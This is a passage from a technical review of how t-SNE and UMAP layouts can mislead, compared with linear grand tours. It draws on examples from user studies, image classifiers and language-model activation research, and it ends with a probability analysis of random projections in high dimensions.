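This makes it likely that the published plot exaggerates the gaps. But the paper goes further, saying the plot suggests separation "where there is none". The two projections it prints can't establish that, since another view might show a wider gap. A support vector machine could easily find the widest straight gap between any two clusters in nine dimensions, but the paper reports no such calculation. The meshes don't help much, because the paper contradicts itself about them. According to the text, the preferred layout's mesh stays near the middle of each cloud, but according to a caption, it is the published layout's mesh that fails to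 spread out. The RMSE is also weak evidence about gaps.

The same paper's image example uses 7,877 handwritten "1"s from the MNIST digit collection. Each image has 784 pixels, and ten principal components keep 83% of the variance. Six layouts, made with five methods, all show a single large mass of points. The two t-SNE layouts have the lowest RMSE, but both contain a small clump near the edge of the mass that a reader could easily take for a tight, separate group. In the tour, the mass is a curved band, and the clump's points are thinly scattered inside the curve. t-SNE apparently packed a sparse region together, as it did with the sheet.

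Although the clump is not a dense cluster, most of the "1"s in it have a flag at the top and a base line at the bottom, so they do form a recognisable type. Dismissing the clump as an artefact would have missed this. Elsewhere in the layout, the digits change gradually from a right slant to a left slant. The points with large residuals in the main mass are badly written digits, so the residuals also helped to find unusual images.

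### Layouts compared with other layouts

*dtour*, by Fritz Lekschas and Nezar Abdennur, uses "tour" for animations between finished layouts as well as for linear projections. One animation between layouts goes from strong attraction to strong repulsion, using 70,000 images of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. In the layout closest to UMAP, they noticed a tight cluster of 96 dots among the shirts, dresses and pullovers, far from the main trouser cluster. All 96 images were of short trousers. The same dots were spread out in a layout with stronger attraction, and they conclude that the tight cluster is an artefact of repulsion.

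The images suggest otherwise, because every member of the cluster is a short pair of trousers. Fashion-MNIST gives all trousers the same label, so neither the labels nor chance can easily explain this. The paper suggests that their compact outline resembles an upper-body garment, which would explain their position and might also explain why they are together. The layout with stronger attraction could be the misleading one, since strong attraction tends to merge groups. One could settle this by finding the 15 nearest neighbours of each of the 96 images in the original pixels and counting how many belong to the same cluster. The paper's comparison uses no linear projections or full-space distances.

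Lekschas and Abdennur also noticed that some boot-like bags stayed on the border between bags and footwear in every layout. They suggest that positions on a boundary may be more trustworthy than the tightness of a cluster. However, the layouts are not independent, because they all come from the same neighbour graph.

Another of their animations compares four language models. Each model turned the titles and abstracts of three million scientific preprints into vectors, and UMAP made a layout from each set. The broad topics looked similar in all four layouts, but a compact cluster of about 1,200 papers appeared only with the newest model, F2LLM-v2-8B. Of these papers, 84% were about physics education. Lekschas and Abdennur think this model groups them by writing style. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from UMAP, which was run separately for each model. The distances among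 the 1,200 papers in each model's vectors would be better evidence.

### Structure missing from a component tour

Lekschas and Abdennur compared a UMAP layout of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains with linear projections of the same cells, using a little tour through successive pairs of the first eight principal components. Cells from an early embryonic stage formed the same continuous progression in both.

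Two other kinds of cell looked different in the UMAP layout than in the tour. Cells of the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the fluid around the brain, formed a single cluster throughout the tour but two distant clusters in the layout. Blood cells formed a separate cluster in the layout, but the tour showed no comparable gap around them. The paper treats both differences as artefacts, on the principle that structure present in UMAP but absent from the tour "must have been introduced by the non-linear embedding".

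The principle holds only if the tour shows everything that was put into UMAP. The main text specifies only that UMAP used the same PCA space, without giving the number of components. Lekschas calls the comparison an "8D PCA tour" in *Say 👋 to dtour*, but this may describe only the tour and not the input to UMAP. The number of components varies widely between studies. Gamage and colleagues used nine as input to their layout methods for the blood cells, and Lee and colleagues used 25 as input to t-SNE for the retina cells. If the input to UMAP had more than eight, the missing gaps could lie in the ninth component or later.

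A small, distinct group can easily be missing from the first few components, because PCA ranks directions by their variance over all cells. If a fraction $f$ of the cells lies at a distance $D$ from the rest, the separation adds

$$f(1-f)D^2$$

to the variance along the line between the two group means. With 1% of the cells at a distance of 10, this is only 0.99. Ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 1 contributes about as much. If other differences between cells produce much larger variances, even such a clear gap may not appear in the first eight components. Blood cells come from a different embryonic tissue than neurons do, so it would be no surprise if they formed a distinct group.

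If UMAP instead received exactly eight components, the little tour would stop at no more than eight of their 28 pairs. Monash Bioinformatics Platform warns in a teaching page on dimension reduction that a biological pattern may be mixed across several components, so removing one of them from the view will not work well in general. Views of two components at a time have the same problem.

For example, suppose a small group differs from the other cells by 1.5 standard deviations in each of the eight components, and both groups are round Gaussians. In a plot of any two components, the centres are $1.5\sqrt{2} = 2.1$ standard deviations apart, and the best straight dividing line leaves about 14% of each group on the wrong side. Along the diagonal through all eight components, the centres are $1.5\sqrt{8} = 4.2$ standard deviations apart, and the error falls to about 2%. The moving frames between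 two pairs combine only a few neighbouring components, so they separate the groups little better than the pairs do. UMAP calculates distances from all eight components, so it could separate groups that overlap in every frame of the little tour.

A more informative test would look at the direction in which each supposed artefact should be visible. For the choroid plexus, this is the line between the means of the two UMAP clusters, calculated in all the components that UMAP received. For the blood cells, it is the line between their mean and the mean of the others. A user could search for such views in dtour's manual mode, and its grand tour would at least cover oblique directions, but neither would reveal a group enclosed by a shell.

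Biological evidence also suggests that the choroid plexus cells may not be a single group. Dani, Herbst and colleagues mapped this tissue in developing, adult and aged mice, and describe several cell types, subtypes and states among its epithelial and mesenchymal cells across ages and brain ventricles. Nobody has shown that the two UMAP clusters correspond to any of these differences, but a real split is a serious possibility.

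### The Monash user study

In all these examples, experts look for faults in plots of data they know well. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, another chapter of Lakshika's thesis at Monash University, instead tests what untrained people see. The study had 127 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant saw a layout next to a tour and had to decide whether both showed the same data.

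The main trials used 18 simulated four-dimensional datasets. Each contained three clusters of different sizes and shapes, such as spirals, cubes and cones, with two close together and the third further away. The researchers varied the distances between the cluster centres in five steps, so that the clusters ranged from strongly overlapping to clearly separate. They made the layouts with t-SNE, UMAP, PHATE, TriMAP and PaCMAP at default settings.

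Every participant completed 20 trials. In 15 of them, the layout and the tour came from the same data, with each method appearing at three of the five distances. In four, they came from different data, so that participants couldn't succeed by always answering "same". The remaining trial was an attention check. The analysis covers only the 15 same-data trials, giving $127 \times 15 = 1{,}905$ judgements.

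The chapter measures separation in two ways. One is the ratio

$$\text{BW} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, \lVert \bar x_i - \bar x \rVert}{\sum_i \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert x_j - \bar x_i \rVert},$$

which compares the distances of the cluster means $\bar x_i$ from the overall mean $\bar x$ with the distances of the points from their own cluster means. Here $C_i$ is cluster $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of points. The other is the smallest distance between points in different clusters, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then put through an exponential function. For each measure, a logistic regression estimates how the log-odds of the answer "same" change with separation:

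| Method | Slope for BW ratio (95% interval) | Slope for minimum distance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 1.15 (0.19 to 2.11) | 0.59 (0.20 to 0.98) |
| PaCMAP | 0.51 (−0.43 to 1.45) | 0.22 (−0.16 to 0.60) |
| TriMAP | 0.03 (−0.92 to 0.99) | 0.20 (−0.20 to 0.59) |
| PHATE | −0.92 (−1.97 to 0.13) | −0.35 (−0.76 to 0.06) |
| t-SNE | −2.61 (−3.83 to −1.40) | −0.78 (−1.20 to −0.35) |

The BW ratio also runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so its slopes describe the change from the least to the most separated data. For UMAP, the odds of "same" rise by a factor of $e^{1.15}$, or 3.2. If half the participants agreed at the lowest separation, about 76% would agree at the highest. For t-SNE, the odds fall by a factor of 13.6, which would reduce agreement from, for example, 80% to 23%. With the minimum distance, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.8 for UMAP and fall by a factor of about 3.8 for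 t-SNE over the full range, so the size of the t-SNE effect depends heavily on the measure of separation. The intervals for the other three methods include zero.

A dataset made up of a curved band, a hemisphere and a pyramid shows how such a decline can happen. At the largest separation, the UMAP layout showed three well-separated clusters, as the tour did, while the t-SNE layout had small gaps and split one cluster in two. Participants who saw four clusters in the t-SNE layout and three in the tour had good reason to answer "different". On another dataset, with a small separation, two of three participants matched the t-SNE layout to the tour and none matched the UMAP layout. The chapter warns that single plots like these received only three to six judgements each.

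When the data are the same, this study counts the answer "different" as an error, but it can also mean that a participant noticed a real distortion. Judging whether people can reliably match views of the same data also requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often they answer "same" when the data differ. Suppose that 76% answer "same" for a UMAP layout and a tour of the same data. That would be strong evidence that they can match the views if only 20% said so for different data, but very weak evidence if 70% did. The researchers collected about 500 judgements on different data but didn't analyse them, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. All of those trials used the same distance setting, so even analysing them couldn't show whether the rate changes with distance.

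The study also reports no baseline for a faithful layout. The chapter's conclusion mentions PCA plots as a positive control, but neither the design nor the results include any. The regression allows for differences between participants but has no separate term for differences between datasets. Since all the judgements come from 18 sets of shapes, the intervals may be too narrow for a claim about clusters in general.

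Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices were more likely than advanced users to dismiss clusters in a plot as spurious, so the participants on Prolific may react differently from researchers who use t-SNE every day. The participants also had no mesh or linked brushing, and none of the datasets came from a neural network.

### Independent tests

Dianne Cook co-wrote the papers behind both liminal and quollr, and the user study comes from her university. Lekschas and Abdennur work elsewhere but were also demonstrating their own software. All these researchers chose their own examples, and nearly all their linear tours covered between four and twelve dimensions. Gamage and colleagues write that analysts tend to choose layouts with big gaps, and that a tour of the data then almost always shows none. Their claim is based on experience with many such plots, but they give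 no count.

There appears to be no controlled experiment on whether analysts keep or correct a conclusion drawn from a layout after checking it with a tour. The experiment by Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit comes closest, but it used colours to show full-space distances and did not include a tour.

*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) tests a different kind of check with people who brought their own data. One participant was training a model to distinguish breast cancer lesions from normal tissue. The model produced a vector of 2,048 numbers for each of 1,500 mammogram patches, and the participant compared five UMAP layouts of these vectors, each with a different random start. The comparison exposed a projection error that the participant would probably have missed in any single layout. The participant also believed that points which stayed together in all five layouts were likely to be close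 in the full space. This is less certain, because all five runs used the same vectors and could repeat the same mistake.

*Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to show what a neural network has learned, and describes an informal test of such plots. Many readers expect a badly trained network to produce a visibly worse plot. The researchers showed colleagues plots from four networks, three with an accuracy above 90% and one with about 70%, and asked them to find the bad one. About half succeeded, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The test shows that the plots are a weak guide to a network's accuracy, but nobody repeated it with a tour, so it is unknown whether a tour would have helped.

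## Tours of neural network activations

Plots like these are also common in research on language models. Some papers support their interpretation of a plot with a calculation or an experiment, while others offer little besides the plot. Published tours of neural networks are much rarer, and nearly all show small image classifiers.

### Groups in plots of language model activations

Each block of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded these outputs in the middle blocks of GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B as the models processed text from old books. In UMAP plots of 500,000 outputs, attention and MLP outputs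 occupied distinct regions, which the authors present as their main finding.

A PCA plot showed the same separation, but each of its dots is the average of the vectors at one layer and text position over all samples, 128 for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMa. Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors to reduce clutter. Averaging can create a gap between groups that overlap. Suppose the means of two groups are 1 unit apart and the individual vectors scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1. The best dividing line then leaves 31% of each group on the wrong side. Averages of 64 independent vectors have a standard deviation of only 1/8, so they form two compact clusters with a clear gap. The PCA plot therefore shows a gap between the averages, but the individual vectors may still overlap.

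After a reviewer questioned the stability of UMAP, Ning and colleagues repeated the runs. The separation appeared every time, although in some LLaMa plots a few distant outliers left all the other points crowded into a small area. They also found points that overlapped in a UMAP plot but had low similarity in the full space. Their runs are better evidence than most repetitions because they fitted UMAP to one random subset of vectors and plotted another. Attention outputs therefore seem to have mostly other attention outputs as neighbours. It is still unclear whether a gap separates the individual outputs of the two groups. A simple test would be to project them onto the line between the two group means.

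*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) uses t-SNE to compare distilgpt2, gpt2 and the larger gpt2-medium. Each dot is the average of the final layer's vectors over one input from a sentiment classification, addition or question-answering task. The clusters look more distinct in the larger models, and the paper takes this as a sign that larger models represent the tasks more clearly. However, the perplexity was 3, below the usual range, and at such a low setting t-SNE easily breaks data into small clumps.

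The paper also reports that a linear classifier distinguishes the tasks more accurately in the models with clearer clusters. This is better evidence if the classifier is as accurate on inputs it wasn't trained on. But an addition problem looks very different from a question or an opinion, so both the clusters and the accuracy may reflect the wording of the inputs more than the tasks.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) takes more care to rule out false clusters. Its UMAP plot shows 260,000 token sequences, each described by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, which measure how the sequence interacts with parts of the model. These numbers aren't activations, but the plot can mislead in the same ways. The researchers varied `n_neighbors` from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that didn't appear in every plot. This should catch splits caused by low values of `n_neighbors`,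 but not gaps that UMAP exaggerates at every setting. A tour would have been a practical way to look for such gaps, since the data has only 16 dimensions.

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), which also plots susceptibilities, warns that misleading artefacts are not uncommon in UMAP plots. Its method for deciding which clusters are real is the same kind of check as a tour, and relies on PCA and linear classifiers such as support vector machines.

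### Maps of sparse autoencoder features

Other plots show the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to break activation vectors into simpler parts. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes it, the autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ with $p$ numbers into a much longer list $z$, and then uses $z$ to reconstruct $h$:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = g(W_d z + b_d).$$

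Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ but requires most entries of $z$ to be zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Each feature's column of $W_d$, called its decoder vector, gives the feature's direction in activation space.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, and uses UMAP to map the decoder vectors after scaling them to length one. It describes the map as mainly exploratory and qualitative, and doesn't use it to define the features or their groups. That is a reasonable use of UMAP, but readers may still interpret the gaps on the map. The distance between two vectors of length one is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. Two perpendicular features are 1.41 apart, and two with a cosine of 0.3 are 1.18 apart, only 16%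 closer. If most features are nearly perpendicular, as often happens in high-dimensional spaces, most distances in the full space are similar, and even a wide gap on the map may represent a small difference.

*Beyond Accuracy* also compares the maps of models trained on different data. If UMAP ran separately for each model, some of the differences between the maps may come from UMAP. Each dot represents a feature's direction, so neighbouring features don't necessarily respond to the same inputs.

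### Circles and curves

Researchers who look for loops and curves usually prefer linear projections. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week form a circle in a plane of two principal components. The days lie at the corners of a heptagon, with no points between them. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so the days are unlikely to be in calendar order by chance.

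The researchers tested whether the space between the corners has a meaning by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the new activations into the plane they had calculated for the weekdays. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next, as expected if position on the circle represents time. Standard t-SNE doesn't allow this test because it can't place new points.

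*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers another explanation, that the surrounding text may shift all the weekdays in the same direction. A Monday could then land between Monday and Tuesday without moving around the circle, because the same text would have shifted Tuesday too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text that end in a weekday. They used 16,879 to find the weekday subspace and kept the rest for analysis. For each excerpt, they also replaced the final word with each of the seven days. If the text shifts all the weekdays together, all seven points should move by the same amount. As the title indicates, the paper rejects the ring. A tour could not have settled this question because it shows only the points' positions.

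In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more complex curve while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three the curve twists in a more complicated way.

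The 95% refers to differences between averages, so individual activations may scatter widely around the curve. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from single activations were typically off by about five characters, which suggests some scatter. The curve's twists don't show that the model counts in cycles. In a toy model, Gurnee and colleagues arranged 150 vectors so that each was similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away, and these vectors also formed a rippled curve when projected to five dimensions.

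The paper also tested the picture by changing the model's activations. Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected only the prediction of line breaks, and replacing the activations in it with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. It is unclear how general the result is. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported results that contradict Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

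### Watching a classifier learn

The best-known example of touring neural network activations is *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, in which Li, Zhao and Scheidegger trained small image classifiers for 99 epochs, or passes through the training data, and recorded their activations during training. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the training error almost stopped falling around epochs 14 and 21 and then dropped again. The network learned the other eight digits early, but it began to recognise 1s only at epoch 14 and 7s only at epoch 21.

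Both changes are easy to see in a fixed linear view of the ten-dimensional softmax layer, where a dot moves only if its own activation vector changes. They are hard to find in t-SNE and UMAP plots. Between epochs 13 and 14, the main change was in the activations for the 1s, but all the dots in the t-SNE and UMAP plots moved. The only clear sign of the change in the UMAP plots was that the 1s grew into a new tentacle. The t-SNE and UMAP plots also kept changing until the end of training, although the network had begun to stabilise by epoch 30.

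A graph of the error for each digit shows the same two events, so a researcher who already suspects a difference between digits doesn't need a tour. But a tour also shows patterns that the researcher didn't think to measure. For example, in a tour of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, most training images settled in the corners for their classes while test images kept moving back and forth. The authors interpret this as overfitting.

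### Two-way and three-way confusion

The softmax layer is unusually easy to read in a linear view. If $s_k$ is the network's confidence in class $k$ and $a_k$ is the $k$-th row of the projection matrix, the dot lies at

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{10} s_k\, a_k .$$

An image that the network assigns to class $k$ with full confidence lands at $a_k$, the corner for that class. An image with a confidence of 0.5 in each of two classes lands halfway between their corners. Users can drag the corners to design their own view.

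Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used this to study a classifier for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The dots for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle and lay mostly near its edges, so the network mostly confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. The dots for pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, which they call a true three-way confusion. t-SNE wrongly separated the shoe classes. UMAP isolated them correctly, but its plots didn't distinguish the three-way confusion in epochs 5 and 10 from the two-way confusions later in training.

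An image that the network divides evenly among three classes always lands in the centre of their triangle in a linear view, so an empty centre proves that no such image is among those displayed. A dot in the centre, however, may be a different kind of image. In the most symmetrical view of three classes, their corners form an equilateral triangle and the other seven corners all land at its centre. A coat that the network confidently mistakes for a bag would then appear in the same place as an image divided among the three classes. To check, the user can drag one of the seven corners away from the centre or read the image's ten confidence values.

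The authors found the triangle of shoes by combining the grand tour with manual dragging, and the other views by dragging, guided by the known class names. These examples show that linear views can reveal confusions, but provide little evidence about how often a random tour would find them on its own.

In another experiment, the authors altered 89 images of the digit 8 step by step until the network classified them as 0s with high confidence. In the softmax layer, the altered images ended up in the same corner as genuine 0s. In the layer before it, the two groups could still be told apart, because the altered images stayed near the boundary between 8 and 0 and formed a separate plane.

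### Aligning one layer with the next

To follow images through the network, a tour has to move smoothly from one layer to the next. Moving each dot in a straight line from its old position to its new one can suggest changes that are not there. Suppose a layer with two numbers multiplies both by −1, which turns the plot by 180 degrees. During the animation, a dot that starts at $x$ is at $(1-2t)x$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Halfway through, all the dots meet in the centre, as if the network had made all the images identical.

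Li, Zhao and Scheidegger avoid this with the singular value decomposition, which splits any linear step into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. (A "rotation" may include a reflection here.) If $x$ is a row of activations and $W$ the layer's weight matrix, then

$$xW = x\,U\,\Sigma\,V^{\mathsf T},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are rotations and $\Sigma$ contains the stretching factors. A tour rotates the data anyway, so the two rotations add nothing that it wouldn't show. The animation can therefore start from $xU$ and end at $xU\Sigma$. If the stretching factors are 3 and 0.5, a point at $(2, 4)$ after the first rotation moves to $(6, 2)$. In the example with −1, both factors are 1 and the dots don't move at all.

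Between linear steps, the network applies functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A rotation cannot reproduce this change, so its effect remains visible in the animation. After aligning the layers in this way, the authors traced the separation of shoes from other clothes in Fashion-MNIST back to layer 5. For the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, they wrote out the full weight matrix. This brute-force solution becomes computationally demanding in larger networks.

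### Five components instead of two

Cook and Laa include a similar example in *Neural networks and deep learning*, a chapter of their online book. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units on Fashion-MNIST and recorded this layer's activations for the 10,000 test images. A plot of the first two principal components shows clear groups, with bags far from shoes. In a tour of the first five components, the classes still form tighter clusters than in the original pixels, but the clusters are less neat than in the two-component plot. The bags, for example, remain separate from the other classes but vary widely in some directions.

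The tour shows how the hidden layer arranges the images, not how the network classifies them. In the chapter's error table, the network puts only 16 of the 1,000 bags in the right class and labels 730 as sneakers. Overall, the table shows 3,763 correct answers out of 10,000, although the text describes the model as good. The chapter doesn't explain the discrepancy, which might come from a fault in training or in reloading the saved network. Either way, a distinct cluster in a hidden layer doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it in the expected way.

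Another example in the chapter has the opposite problem. A network with two hidden units classified three species of penguin from four body measurements. Cook and Laa projected the measurements onto the plane defined by the network's weights. This view shows no large gap between Gentoo penguins and the other species, although other views of the same measurements do. The network did not use this gap, the clearest difference in the data, but still classified about 96% of the test penguins correctly.

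### Tours based on class directions

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, used the class labels to choose better views. They studied two larger image classifiers, VGG15 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on Fashion-MNIST. For each class $k$, they took the activations $X_k$ of its images at one layer, subtracted the class average to get $\tilde X_k$, and found the direction of greatest variance,

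$$\theta_k = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1} \lVert \tilde X_k\, \theta \rVert^2 .$$

The direction for each class is the first principal component of that class alone. The directions for two classes, adjusted to be perpendicular, give a view for that pair. The tour then rotates from one pair's view to the next, for example from planes and trucks to cars and trucks.

Hoyt and Owen compared these planned tours with random ones. In layer 56 of VGG15, the random tour showed ten comet-like shapes pointing away from a common centre, but it was hard to see how they related to one another. The planned tour showed that the comets for planes and trucks are perpendicular and that the comet for trucks bends towards cars. The random tour was less informative even though it had the considerable advantage of moving only within the space spanned by the ten class directions. Hoyt and Owen based this comparison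 on their own impressions and did not test the tours on other viewers.

Their study also comes closest to checking a t-SNE plot of a network with linear projections. In the early layers of ResNet50, t-SNE split the bags of Fashion-MNIST into two widely separated clusters. When Hoyt and Owen projected the bags onto their class direction, the histogram had two clear peaks by layer 27. The bags at one end were purses with raised straps, and those at the other were clutches and satchels without them. Few points lay between the peaks, so the split in the t-SNE plot reflects a real, sparsely filled slab between the two kinds of bag in the full space.

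Later in the network, the distinction between the two kinds of image weakened but didn't disappear, although the network doesn't need it for its task. The t-SNE clusters joined and finally merged, which makes the distinction look lost. But even at the last layer examined, the histogram still had two peaks, now nearly touching, and the images at its ends were still of different kinds.

t-SNE made the opposite error with sandals. It showed no clear split, while the histograms at intermediate layers had two peaks, one for flat sandals and one for high-heeled sandals. For trousers, neither the histogram nor the most extreme images suggested two groups. Hoyt and Owen thus confirmed one split and found another that t-SNE had missed. However, their method projects each class onto only one direction, so it would miss groups that are separated only along a perpendicular direction.

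### UMAP Tour

Larger networks have too many activations to tour directly. In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) studied the image classifiers GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, whose layers can have hundreds of thousands of activations. They averaged the activations at neighbouring image positions, which left tens of thousands. They then used UMAP to reduce these to 15 dimensions and displayed the result with a grand tour.

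This tour can't confirm a UMAP cluster, because a gap in one of its views proves only that the 15-dimensional embedding has a gap, which UMAP may have created or widened. But the study provides evidence that two-dimensional UMAP plots lose some neighbour structure that UMAP could have preserved with more dimensions. On a GoogLeNet layer with 40,768 numbers, UMAP's loss fell considerably from two to four dimensions, fell a little more up to eight and then levelled off. On the 1,000-number softmax layer, it kept falling up to the largest number of dimensions tested.

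To compare two layers or two networks, the program has to rotate one embedding to match the other. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the same images in the same order, it looks for the rotation $Q$ that minimises

$$\lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of squared distances between matching points. The solution is $Q = UV^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$. This method, called orthogonal Procrustes analysis, also works for layers that aren't connected by a single linear step.

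In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, Li and Scheidegger found a group of images with human faces, although few of the training labels refer to people. Photos of dogs with their owners were first near other photos of people and moved near other photos of dogs only in later layers. These observations are plausible because the images show what the groups have in common. GoogLeNet also appeared to have a cluster of electronics, buildings and clothes that ResNet-50 lacked, but this is less certain because the separate UMAP runs could again have caused the difference.

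The authors acknowledge that linear methods have theoretical advantages. They chose UMAP because PCA may need many components to cover a large layer, and graphics hardware limits how many a browser can animate smoothly. The controls are also a problem. Ten axes are easy to drag, but a student who later adapted the Distill tour for a maze-solving network found axis handles unusable in 64 dimensions and switched to dragging groups of points. Other researchers had already found a "cheese vector" in the same network, a pattern of activations that represents the cheese at the end of the maze, but the student's tools for colouring activations did not reveal it. Although this was one person's attempt with unfinished software, it is a rare case in which a visual search of a network had a known target.

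### Language models

Most of these networks were modest even when the studies appeared, and all the toured image classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published tour of a language model's activation space. It also found no example of a fitted t-SNE or UMAP layout drawn inside such a space, which Gamage and colleagues have done with other data.

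The comparison of four text-embedding models in *dtour* animates the models' UMAP layouts rather than their vectors. The program combines the four aligned layouts into a table with eight columns, two for each model, and each main view shows one model's pair. The frames in between mix positions from different layouts, so a dot may appear halfway between two clusters only because two models place the text differently. The developers treat only the main views as meaningful and mark the frames in between with visual cues. In a tour of one activation space, every frame would be a projection of a single model's vectors.

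A set of still plots by Ning and colleagues may be the closest thing to such a tour. To see how language models represent a token's position in a text, they averaged activations over samples and layers, reduced the averages to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. They used PCA because UMAP doesn't preserve geometric shapes. For GPT-2, every pair shows a regular wave pattern, which fits earlier reports that its position vectors form a helix in many dimensions. For LLaMa, the early components show a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud, while pairs of later components show no pattern. Plotting only the first two components would have hidden this difference. The 15 plots still omit views that combine more than two of the six components, and any variation outside those six.

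## Why random views fail in thousands of dimensions

A grand tour of a language model's activations would be easy to program, since the projection and animation work the same way in 4,096 dimensions as in ten. But a grand tour picks its views at random, and in thousands of dimensions a random view shows almost none of the variation along any particular direction. So two groups that are far apart in the full space can overlap in every frame a person has time to watch.

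### How much of a direction a random view shows

Let $u$ be the unit vector from the centre of one group to the centre of another. In a view with matrix $A$, the line between the centres keeps a fraction $s = \lVert A^{\mathsf T}u\rVert$ of its length. This fraction is 1 if $u$ lies in the plane of the view and 0 if $u$ is perpendicular to it.

To find out how $s$ varies over random planes, it is easier to fix the plane and point $u$ in a random direction. The answer is the same, because only their relative position matters. An appendix to *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) takes this route. Draw $p$ independent numbers $z_1, \dots, z_p$ from a standard normal distribution and divide the list by its length. This gives a random direction, whose squared length in the plane of the first two axes is

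$$s^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_p^2}.$$

A ratio of this kind follows a Beta distribution, in this case $\text{Beta}\left(1, \frac{p-2}{2}\right)$. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every $p$-energy* (2026) proves the same result for random subspaces of any dimension. The average of $s^2$ is $2/p$, and the chance that it reaches a given value $c$ is

$$P(s^2 \ge c) = (1-c)^{(p-2)/2}.$$

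With $c = 0.5$, the line between the groups keeps at least 71% of its length on the screen.

A loop is harder to see, because it extends in two directions and a view has to show both. If one of them is perpendicular to the screen, the loop looks like a line. Absil, Edelman and Koev (2005), in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces*, derive the chance that two random planes lie within a given angle of each other. From their formula, the chance that every direction in the loop's plane keeps a squared length of at least $c$ is

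$$\frac{(1-c)^{p-2}}{p-1}\,F,$$

where $F$ is a correction between 1 and $1/c$. For $c = 0.5$, the two formulas give:

| Dimensions $p$ | Chance of showing a given direction | Chance of showing a given loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 20 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 50 | 6 in 100 million | about $10^{-16}$ |
| 4,096 | about $10^{-616}$ | about $10^{-1236}$ |

Asimov (1983), in *The Grand Tour*, the preprint that introduced the method, used the same kind of probability to calculate how long a tour must be. If a random plane has a chance $P$ of lying within some angle of a given view, a tour needs at least $1/P$ views to come that close to every plane. For an angle of 45 degrees, which corresponds to $c = 0.5$, a tour needs at least 1,400 views in ten dimensions and 2.8 million in twenty. Asimov's tables stop at twenty dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a grand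 tour still comes that close to every plane eventually, but only after at least $10^{1236}$ views. Cook, Buja and colleagues (1995), in *Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit*, warned that a grand tour may never visit the interesting views and that the problem gets worse as $p$ increases.

Some structures are visible from a wider range of views than others. *Squintability and Other Metrics for Assessing Projection Pursuit Indexes* (2024) uses the term "squint angle" for how far a view can be from the best one before the structure stops being visible. Clusters that are far apart have a large squint angle, but in thousands of dimensions nearly all views are further from the best one than that angle.

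### A correct layout that looks wrong

Take again the two groups in 4,096 dimensions whose centres lie 10 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and let each consist of 2,500 activation vectors. A view that contains the line between the centres has a clear gap, but in a typical random view the centres are only

$$10 \times \sqrt{2/4096} \approx 0.22$$

standard deviations apart. The best dividing line then puts about 46% of the points on the wrong side, when guessing would put 50% there.

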